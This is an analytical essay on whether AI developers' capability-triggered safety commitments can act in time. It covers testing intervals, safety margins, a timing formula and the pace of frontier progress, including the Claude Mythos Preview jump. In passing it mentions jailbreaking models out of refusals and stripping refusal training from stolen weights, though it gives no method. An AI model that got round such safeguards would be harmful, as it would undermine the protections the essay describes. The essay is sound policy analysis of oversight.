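# Whether capability-triggered AI safety commitments can keep pace with rapid AI progress

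## What a capability trigger is and what keeping pace requires

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model reaches a stated capability, its developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading AI developers have published such promises since 2023. The promises cover abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing AI research without people. They are conditional because nobody knows when a model will acquire these abilities, and because the safeguards are difficult and costly, so developers require them only for models that show evidence of danger.

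A capability trigger works only if the evidence comes early enough, because tests take time to run and safeguards take time to build, and models keep improving in the meantime.

### An example: biological weapons

A typical threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. For these systems, Anthropic promises to screen for dangerous use with separate programs called classifiers, exempt only trusted users, keep looking for ways around the protections, and protect the model itself with security controls.

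In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky works through a similar commitment in more detail. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The commitment takes effect once a model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

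Both halves are necessary. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often talk a model out of refusing, which is called jailbreaking. Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would be unsafe if the wrong people obtained its weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training.

Determining whether a model has reached the threshold is harder than defining the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would ask determined novices to make and release a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group working without it. Testers can have volunteers attempt harmless versions of the hardest laboratory steps, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to manage the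 real task, but passing them doesn't show that it can. A developer who acts on a pass will therefore usually act early, which leaves a margin that Karnofsky calls a buffer.

Companies also word their thresholds differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind considers whether it adds expected harm "at severe scale".

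### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state what level of capability its current protections could handle, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first such policy, had taken effect a week earlier, on September 19, 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks.

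Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, took the name "if-then commitment" from an earlier paper and used it for the general form, which a company could adopt or a regulator could enforce. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK Government had already announced that 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commit the signatories to monitoring how close a model is to breaching a threshold. Without this monitoring, a company might learn of a breach only after it had happened.

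Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. More than half of the twelve dated from that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers. Such frameworks have therefore become standard among leading developers, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises them for "weak teeth", since some lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

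### The parts of a commitment

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a promised response is required. The trigger is the observation or judgement that sets off that response, and it can occur without proof that a model has reached the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models to be over a threshold. The trigger in these cases was the developers' doubt, since no test had shown that the models were over a threshold.

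Most triggers depend on checkpoint evaluations, which are tests run at set points, such as before release or after a set increase in the computing power used for training. The safety margin is the gap between the capability level that activates the trigger and the level at which the danger is thought to begin.

To measure that distance, developers need a scale of progress. Raw training compute is a poor one because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of compute. Effective compute corrects for this by counting a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency as twice the compute. If a developer triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

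A model's capabilities depend on inference compute and scaffolding as well as training. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering or acting, and more of it allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. If that is right, a trigger tied to training compute alone could miss the second model. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, several attempts or copies of itself. A test with poor scaffolding and little inference compute underestimates what the model can do, so the model appears further from the trigger than it is.

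### The timing condition

Suppose that some indicator of ability doubles every T months. The indicator might be effective compute, or it might be the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Suppose also that the trigger sits a factor m below the danger level. The indicator then has to double log₂(m) times to cross the margin, which gives

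warning time = T × log₂(m)

The clock starts when the indicator reaches the trigger level, whether or not anyone is looking. In the worst case that happens just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The developer then has to run the test, argue about the result and decide. After that comes the safeguard lead time, the time needed to build the promised safeguards and put them in place. So the commitment keeps pace only if

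T × log₂(m) ≥ longest gap between tests + time to test and decide + safeguard lead time

Suppose the indicator doubles every 7 months and the trigger is set at a quarter of the danger level, so that m = 4. The indicator then takes two doublings, or 14 months, to go from the trigger to the danger level. If the developer tests every 6 months, needs 1 month to test and decide, and needs 6 months to build the safeguards, the total is 13 months, and the commitment holds with a month to spare. If progress is twice as fast (T = 3.5 months), the warning time falls to 7 months but the developer still needs 13, so the safeguards arrive 6 months after the indicator reaches the danger level.

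The table shows what a developer could do about it at the faster rate. These numbers are illustrative too.

| Change made at T = 3.5 months | Warning time | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every month | 7 months | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 | 1 month late |
| Build the safeguards in 3 months | 7 months | 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 | 3 months late |
| Put the trigger at a sixteenth of the danger level | 14 months | 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 | 1 month to spare |

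Only the wider margin is enough by itself, but to keep the same amount of warning, the developer must square it each time the doubling time halves, from 4 to 16 and then to 256. A trigger set that low will fire on many models that are nowhere near dangerous. METR warned in 2023 that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early signs without constant false alarms.

Anthropic's first policy applied similar reasoning in units of effective compute, with a sixfold margin deliberately set above the fourfold interval between tests. For biological weapons, though, probably no one can estimate m reliably. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn companies' thresholds into common quantitative limits and found too little biological evidence to support one. If the danger begins at half the level the developer assumed, a margin of 4 is actually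 2, and at the slower rate the 14 months of warning become 7.

### How the condition can break

The condition can break through speed, jumps, post-release gains, spread to other actors, and slow responses.

In the worked example, faster progress shortens T and leaves everything else unchanged. The problem gets worse if T also becomes unpredictable. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) worries about AI systems that automate AI research because they would make it difficult to bound the rate of progress. Painter is METR's policy director and supports these commitments.

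The formula also assumes smooth growth, but developers produce models in discrete steps. If one release raises the indicator by more than a factor of m, the developer can go from a model just under the trigger to one already past the danger level, with no warning. Smaller jumps shorten the warning. With m = 4 and T = 7 months, if one model is just below the trigger and the next doubles the indicator, 7 months of warning remain instead of 14. Under Anthropic's 2023 plan for overshoot, if a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

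A post-release gain is an increase in what a model can do after it was tested, without training a new model from scratch. Better scaffolding or further fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower task) can produce one. The gain shrinks the margin, but the test result on file stays the same. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own framework, where it treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted by METR).

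Even if one developer meets the timing condition perfectly, the danger can still come from elsewhere. Karnofsky expected any given set of capabilities to become cheaper and easier to produce, which would let companies that have made no commitments produce them too. If a model with those capabilities is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, so no later safeguard can restrict its use.

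Slow responses increase the other side of the inequality. Some of the delay is organisational, as when staff dispute a result or a decision waits for a board, but developing the safeguards may cause more of it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that compliance at higher levels might sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs. For the most extreme capabilities, METR thought the necessary science might take a long and hard-to-predict time, so there is no number for that lead time to put into the formula.

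### The case for the design

Supporters of if-then commitments allow for the possibility that safeguards will not be ready in time. In that case, as Painter describes the idea, the company halts further work on capabilities until it is ready to implement them. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever it could scale up models faster than it could comply with its safety commitments, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

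If a developer actually halts at the trigger, its own models stop improving while it builds the safeguards, so the condition no longer includes the lead time. In the fast example, the time needed falls from 13 months to 7, so the 7 months of warning are just enough. If the developer then misses the deadline, it loses time and revenue, but the public is no worse off. It has even more leeway with safeguards that are needed only once a model is in use, because it can finish the model and delay the release. Security against theft, however, must be in place as soon as the dangerous model exists.

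Supporters also expect companies to start preparing long before the trigger fires. A firm that foresees a dangerous capability in a few years can work out what people and research it needs now, so that only the work still unfinished at the trigger has to fit within the warning time. Painter reports having seen leaders hire for security or safety work once they understood that it could one day limit how fast they may develop models.

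Commitments can also change as evidence comes in. Anthropic's first policy suggested that higher levels of risk might call for more frequent tests or a wider margin, and required a post-mortem and a revision after any overshoot. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. A company that revises this often can keep up with new evidence, but it can also loosen a promise shortly before having to keep it. Frequent revision is therefore reassuring only if outsiders can see whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment.

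The argument that has probably won capability triggers the most support is that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think them far off can sign the same commitment, since it requires little beyond testing until there is evidence of those capabilities. I find that a persuasive political reason to adopt one, but wide agreement doesn't lengthen the warning time, and the sceptics' lack of urgency becomes harmful if they are wrong about T.

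The commitments therefore depend on the halt, and supporters have always attached conditions to it. METR proposed in 2023 that a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risk from other developers' work unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky allowed similar escape clauses. Both also said that voluntary promises would not be enough without regulation. Karnofsky cautioned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain them. By 2026 Anthropic was no longer willing to commit unilaterally to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

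## How often developers test and how much margin they leave

A developer directly controls how often it tests and how far below the danger level it sets the trigger, which are two of the quantities in the timing condition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave figures for at least one of the two in their first frameworks, and all three later dropped those figures.

### Anthropic's first rule

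Anthropic (2023) promised to test for the next level of dangerous capability whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even if that happened in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The sixfold margin allowed for some overshoot, because a serious test takes time and usually requires fine-tuning the model first. Suppose a test finds a model just below the trigger. The next compute-based test comes after fourfold growth and the danger level after sixfold growth. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for the training Anthropic intended to continue while it ran the tests. Because Anthropic had promised to pause, it didn't also have to finish building safeguards within that factor of 1.5.

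If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test was too conservative. If the test left more than a sixfold margin, the company could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. This is reasonable because most tests are easier than the real task, but it works only if someone can tell how large the margin is. Within a year, Anthropic found it could not do this with confidence.

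### The review of the first year

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of updates to the policy. The entry for October 2024 lists four ways in which the company had fallen short of the policy's full letter:

- It completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval had ended. Anthropic explained that the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. It then lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work.
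- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best one, or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage arguably required.

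The three days hardly matter, because even if effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows by less than 2% in that time. The unmeasured margin is much more serious, because Anthropic relied on it to justify continuing to train during the tests. The missing techniques could matter for a similar reason. If they would have raised a model's score, the model was closer to the trigger than its result suggested.

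Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. On the margin, it argued that capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. Because the company was judging its own work, its reassurances about risk deserve less weight than its admission that the lapses occurred.

### From a sixfold margin to a written case

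The October 2024 version of the policy kept the fourfold compute interval but removed the sixfold margin. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the quarterly deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods. It also considered the science of testing too immature to predict precisely how much margin a model needed.

By May 2025 Anthropic tested models in two stages. A preliminary assessment determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if automated tests in the relevant domains showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If it qualified, Anthropic did a full assessment, which it aimed to finish within about a month.

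In the full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible improvements came surprisingly fast. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed the threshold. For a model just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could also allow less than fourfold growth before the stronger safeguards were in place.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since doubt about a model now leads to more protection. It also makes the margin harder for outsiders to check, because the standard is now "sufficiently far" below a threshold instead of a factor of six.

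Anthropic promised to carry out the preliminary assessments "routinely" but gave no frequency. The critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects to that word, calls the new schedule weaker than the original, and proposes a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The objection is a good one, because a rule to test after each fourfold increase in effective compute gives no protection if nobody checks how much it has grown.

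Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The July 2026 version sets no margin and no longer fixes when a test must happen. Anthropic still promises to put significant effort into investigating risks, including through capability tests, and publishes periodic risk reports. But it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

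### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Under the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead measures dangerous abilities for each deployment the framework covers, and also tests models during development. OpenAI explained that new reasoning methods could unlock capabilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often than ever. It therefore wanted tests it could run at that pace, with periodic "deeper dives" to check them.

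OpenAI's framework has two capability levels in each area, High and Critical. It doesn't express a margin as a multiple, but reaching High can act as advance notice of Critical. For AI that improves AI, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI reasons that the safety and security work needed at Critical is so extensive that much of it must be done by the time a model is High. The amount of notice depends on how quickly models get from High to Critical.

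One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical in this area, which it calls a lagging indicator, leaves no margin. It is met once AI has cut the time for a generational improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and has kept up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations of models will have arrived before the definition is met. The other definition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could be met sooner.

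OpenAI first reached a Critical level in cybersecurity. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found on August 7 that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be over the threshold. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model was Critical.

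OpenAI therefore took 25 days to go from suspicion to a firm finding. Once it suspected Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, without waiting for the finding. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, so a test just before release would have come too late.

The September finding was still based on the April 2025 framework, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

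In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second version, from February 2025, replaced these intervals with an intention to test regularly and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones.

Google DeepMind calls its triggers alert thresholds. An alert threshold is a result on an early-warning test indicating that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. When a model crosses one, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and prepares a response. If progress becomes too fast for the existing margin, it may also test more often or move the alert threshold. These are the right adjustments under the timing condition, but the company alone decides when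 to make them.

In 2025, Anthropic had a similar early warning for AI research, which was a model's ability to complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Once a model could do this, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no such early stage for automated research, though the company writes that adding one may be sensible.

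| Framework | What starts a test | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or 3 months | Sixfold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated improvements | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed interval | No figure |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold effective compute, or a major breakthrough | No figure |
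| OpenAI, April 2025 | Each covered deployment, with tests during development | No figure; High comes before Critical |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No figure; an early-warning test |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests, and any exceptional increase in capability | No figure; an adjustable alert threshold |

### What the multiples mean in months

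To compare these intervals with the time it takes to build safeguards, one has to convert them into months. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes

12 × log(k) / log(g) months

to grow by a factor k. As an example of normal progress, Anthropic uses a year of ninefold growth, so that g = 9. At double the rate of progress, a single year brings two years' worth, and g = 9 × 9 = 81.

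| Growth in effective compute | At 9-fold a year | At 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Anthropic's room for running tests) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 2-fold (OpenAI's first interval) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's first interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold (Anthropic's first margin) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

If Anthropic had relied on the fourfold interval alone, it would have had 2.2 months at the normal rate to run its tests before a model reached the danger level, enough for the one-month assessment it later aimed for. At double that rate, it would have had 1.1 months, about three days more than the assessment would take. The quarterly tests made the original rule safer. If they also caught gains from compute, the longest gap between tests was three months, which left 6.8 months at the normal rate and 1.9 months at double that rate.

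The conversion assumes that progress is smooth over the year, but effective compute can grow much faster within a single training run. For example, suppose a 100-day run uses compute at a steady rate and ends with ten times as much as the previous model. It would reach four times the previous model's compute on day 40 and six times on day 60. If the previous model was just below the trigger, Anthropic would have had only those 20 days to test the new one before it reached the danger level, which is why the promise to test during training mattered.

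### Whether compute is a good clock

The best argument for measuring testing intervals in effective compute rather than calendar time is that they shorten automatically when progress speeds up. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at double that rate, so a model tested every six months could cross a sixfold margin between tests at the faster rate. Testing every three months would limit the growth between tests to threefold even at that rate. Testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute limits it to fourfold at any speed, provided that the developer can measure effective compute and tests on time.

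Measuring effective compute has become the main difficulty. Anthropic's first policy proposed tracking it through, for example, a model's error in predicting text it had not seen. By 2025 Anthropic was using the performance of pretrained models on relevant tasks. These models have completed only the first, large stage of training, before methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

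Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much more capable without changing this measure. Inference compute can too. In the example from *Beyond Training*, it had the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training compute, which is more than three of Anthropic's fourfold intervals.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem, calling the measurement of effective compute an open research question. It counted later improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. But this meant that a fixed interval covered the gains that effective compute misses, and that interval doesn't shorten when progress speeds up. Anthropic also doubled it in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, when these gains were becoming more important.

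A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by measuring how well its models perform. If a finished model does as well on automated tests as a model with four times the compute would have done, the developer runs a full assessment, whatever caused the gain. Anthropic's preliminary assessment was close to this. But an average over several subjects can hide a large gain in one of them, and the tests can't measure further progress once models answer nearly every question correctly.

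Compute-based intervals are still worth keeping as one of several rules, with a test due as soon as any rule requires it. A poor measure of compute can then fail to trigger a test, but it can't delay one that another rule requires. A poor measure becomes dangerous when a developer relies on it to justify a longer calendar interval.

### Frequent tests or careful ones

Anthropic's reason for testing less often was that rushed tests are worse. This is a real drawback, and we can use the timing condition to weigh it against the benefit of more frequent tests. Suppose a rushed test misses a twofold gain in effective compute. At ninefold growth a year, that error is equivalent to missing 3.8 months of progress. Testing every three months instead of every six shortens the longest gap by only 3 months, so careful tests twice a year are slightly better in this example.

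At 81-fold growth a year, the same error means missing only 1.9 months of progress, and the quarterly tests are better. The two schedules are equally good when effective compute doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. The twofold error is only an assumption, and if the error were larger, careful tests would also be better at higher growth rates. But for an error of any given size, the case for the longer interval weakens as progress accelerates.

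Developers can also test only so often. In 2023 Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every twofold increase in effective compute. At 81-fold growth that interval lasts 1.9 months, so a one-month assessment would take up more than half of it. Some tests would also fall in the middle of training, when results are least reliable because the model has not been through all its fine-tuning. Anthropic planned to do some of that fine-tuning specially for these tests and thought it might have to do all of it at high safety levels, which would make each test even slower.

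More staff and computing power would ease the conflict. The two-stage approach would also help, since a developer would run quick tests often and careful ones only when the quick results justified them. Anthropic allowed for this from the start, saying it might begin with simple multiple-choice questions and go further only if a model did well on them.

A model's failure on the quick test is reassuring only if the testers drew out its best performance. If the quick test leaves out step-by-step reasoning, as some of Anthropic's did in the first year, a capable model may fail it and never be given the careful test. A developer can catch such mistakes by running some careful tests on a fixed schedule, whatever the quick results show. OpenAI's deeper dives could serve this purpose, but OpenAI describes them only as "periodic".

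## How large the jumps between model generations are

Converting safety margins into months treats progress as steady, but progress comes in steps, one model at a time, and a single release can skip the whole margin. Testing every finished model doesn't prevent this, because in that case no finished model falls within the margin. To measure these jumps, researchers need a scale that covers models from different years. They mainly use the time horizon and a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score.

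### What a time horizon measures

METR tests models on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. METR also pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the model gets six attempts at every task, and METR then fits a curve relating success to length. The curve has the form

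chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half. If b = 1, the model succeeds on two thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon, and on four fifths of tasks a quarter as long.

Jumps on this scale are most naturally measured in doublings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who already knows the project.

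Time horizon measurements become unreliable for the longest tasks because there are few of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above that length were unreliable. At shorter lengths, METR (2026) found that the mix of tasks alone can often move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

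The difficulty of multiplying an AI system's time horizon by a given factor also depends on where the system starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A fourfold safety margin could give a lot of protection on one part of the scale and very little on another.

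The speed of the trend is more certain than any one model's position on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. In the timing condition, T is therefore fairly well known, but a given model's distance from the trigger is not.

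### What a capabilities index measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group, borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In its usual form, a model with capability C has an expected score of

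1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the same C has to fit all of a model's results, even a handful of benchmarks can place it on the scale, though with more uncertainty.

The index's zero point and the size of each point depend on how the analyst sets the scale. A point has no meaning in hours or dollars, so gains are more useful when expressed as months of ordinary progress. Leading models' scores on the index have tended to rise fairly linearly, while their time horizons have grown exponentially.

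Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, but only a few models and benchmarks link that data to Anthropic's internal results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on Epoch's index and about 152.5 on the AECI.

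An index stops being reliable when it runs out of hard tests. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because a model that is unusually good at programming will do better on an index with many programming tests.

### The trend from 2025 to 2026

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

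Part of the later acceleration came from better measurement. METR (2026) had relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 it added longer ones. With the new tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, down from 165 with the old ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The new doubling time was still within the old estimate's confidence interval.

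Shortly afterwards, the essay *METR Time Horizons* argued that the pace had roughly doubled around the start of 2024 on both Epoch's index and METR's. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and developers could no longer scale it so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks lasting about a working week.

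| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons*, 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | About 3.5 months | About 11-fold |
| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | Up to late 2026 | About 3.6 months | About 10-fold |

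So the faster case in the worked example, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, is close to the pace METR now measures. In that case, the hypothetical developer with a fourfold margin finished its safeguards six months late.

Individual results are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. These estimates imply a doubling time of about two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been negligible or more than tenfold.

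### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company gave access only to selected partners.

METR's tasks could not measure how large the jump to Mythos Preview was. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd inferred a time horizon of about 40 hours from the model's score on Anthropic's index, but the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours.

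In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies the model and reports its test results, Anthropic used its index to look for a change in the pace of progress. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Opus 4.5, where the index's rise goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The highest comes from a break at Opus 4.6, where it goes from 15.7 to 67.4.

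Both ratios describe the same jump and differ mainly in how many months the calculation spreads it over. A break at Opus 4.6 leaves only two months and one new model on the later line, so 4.28 is very weak evidence of how fast later models would improve. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

For a safety margin, the distance above the old line is more useful. Anthropic gave it in the system card for Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. The line through its leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. That is a lead of

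5.8 / 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months.

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about a month after the announcement, uses Anthropic's earlier chart to estimate that Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the trend line. If Opus 4.6 was on that line, adding the two months since its release means Mythos Preview made seven to nine months of ordinary progress in a single step. Todd's estimate is slightly lower, at about six months of progress in two months. All of these figures have wide error bars because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model.

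Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old line, or about one month ahead, which is within the margin of error. It looked like an ordinary next step from Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic announced it after the jump.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. This is plausible because those models were from an earlier, weaker generation. But Anthropic withheld the details as research-sensitive and called this the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its account. The cause of the jump affects whether to expect another, though not how much of a margin this one used up.

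### What the jump consisted of

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6, a slightly shorter gap than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the jump is not just steady progress accumulated over a longer gap. The choice of dates could still exaggerate Mythos Preview's lead. *How good is Mythos?* notes that its charts date other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, when only a few partners could use it. The fairest comparison would date every model by when its developer first had it working internally. If much of the lead disappeared on those dates, the jump would largely be an effect of how the models were dated.

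A better explanation is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Anthropic may have brought forward several months of progress by using much more computing power for one training run, an increase it might not be able to repeat every few months. In that case, later models of the same size would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. The result for Opus 4.7, from the smaller and cheaper line, fits this explanation well. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute would test it further. If the explanation is right, Mythos Preview's lead should mostly disappear in that comparison.

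The measured size of a jump also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's public index, where it could compare the model with those of every developer. It put Mythos Preview about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one questionable programming benchmark with a better one, and adding a few that Epoch leaves out, raised the estimated lead to two months.

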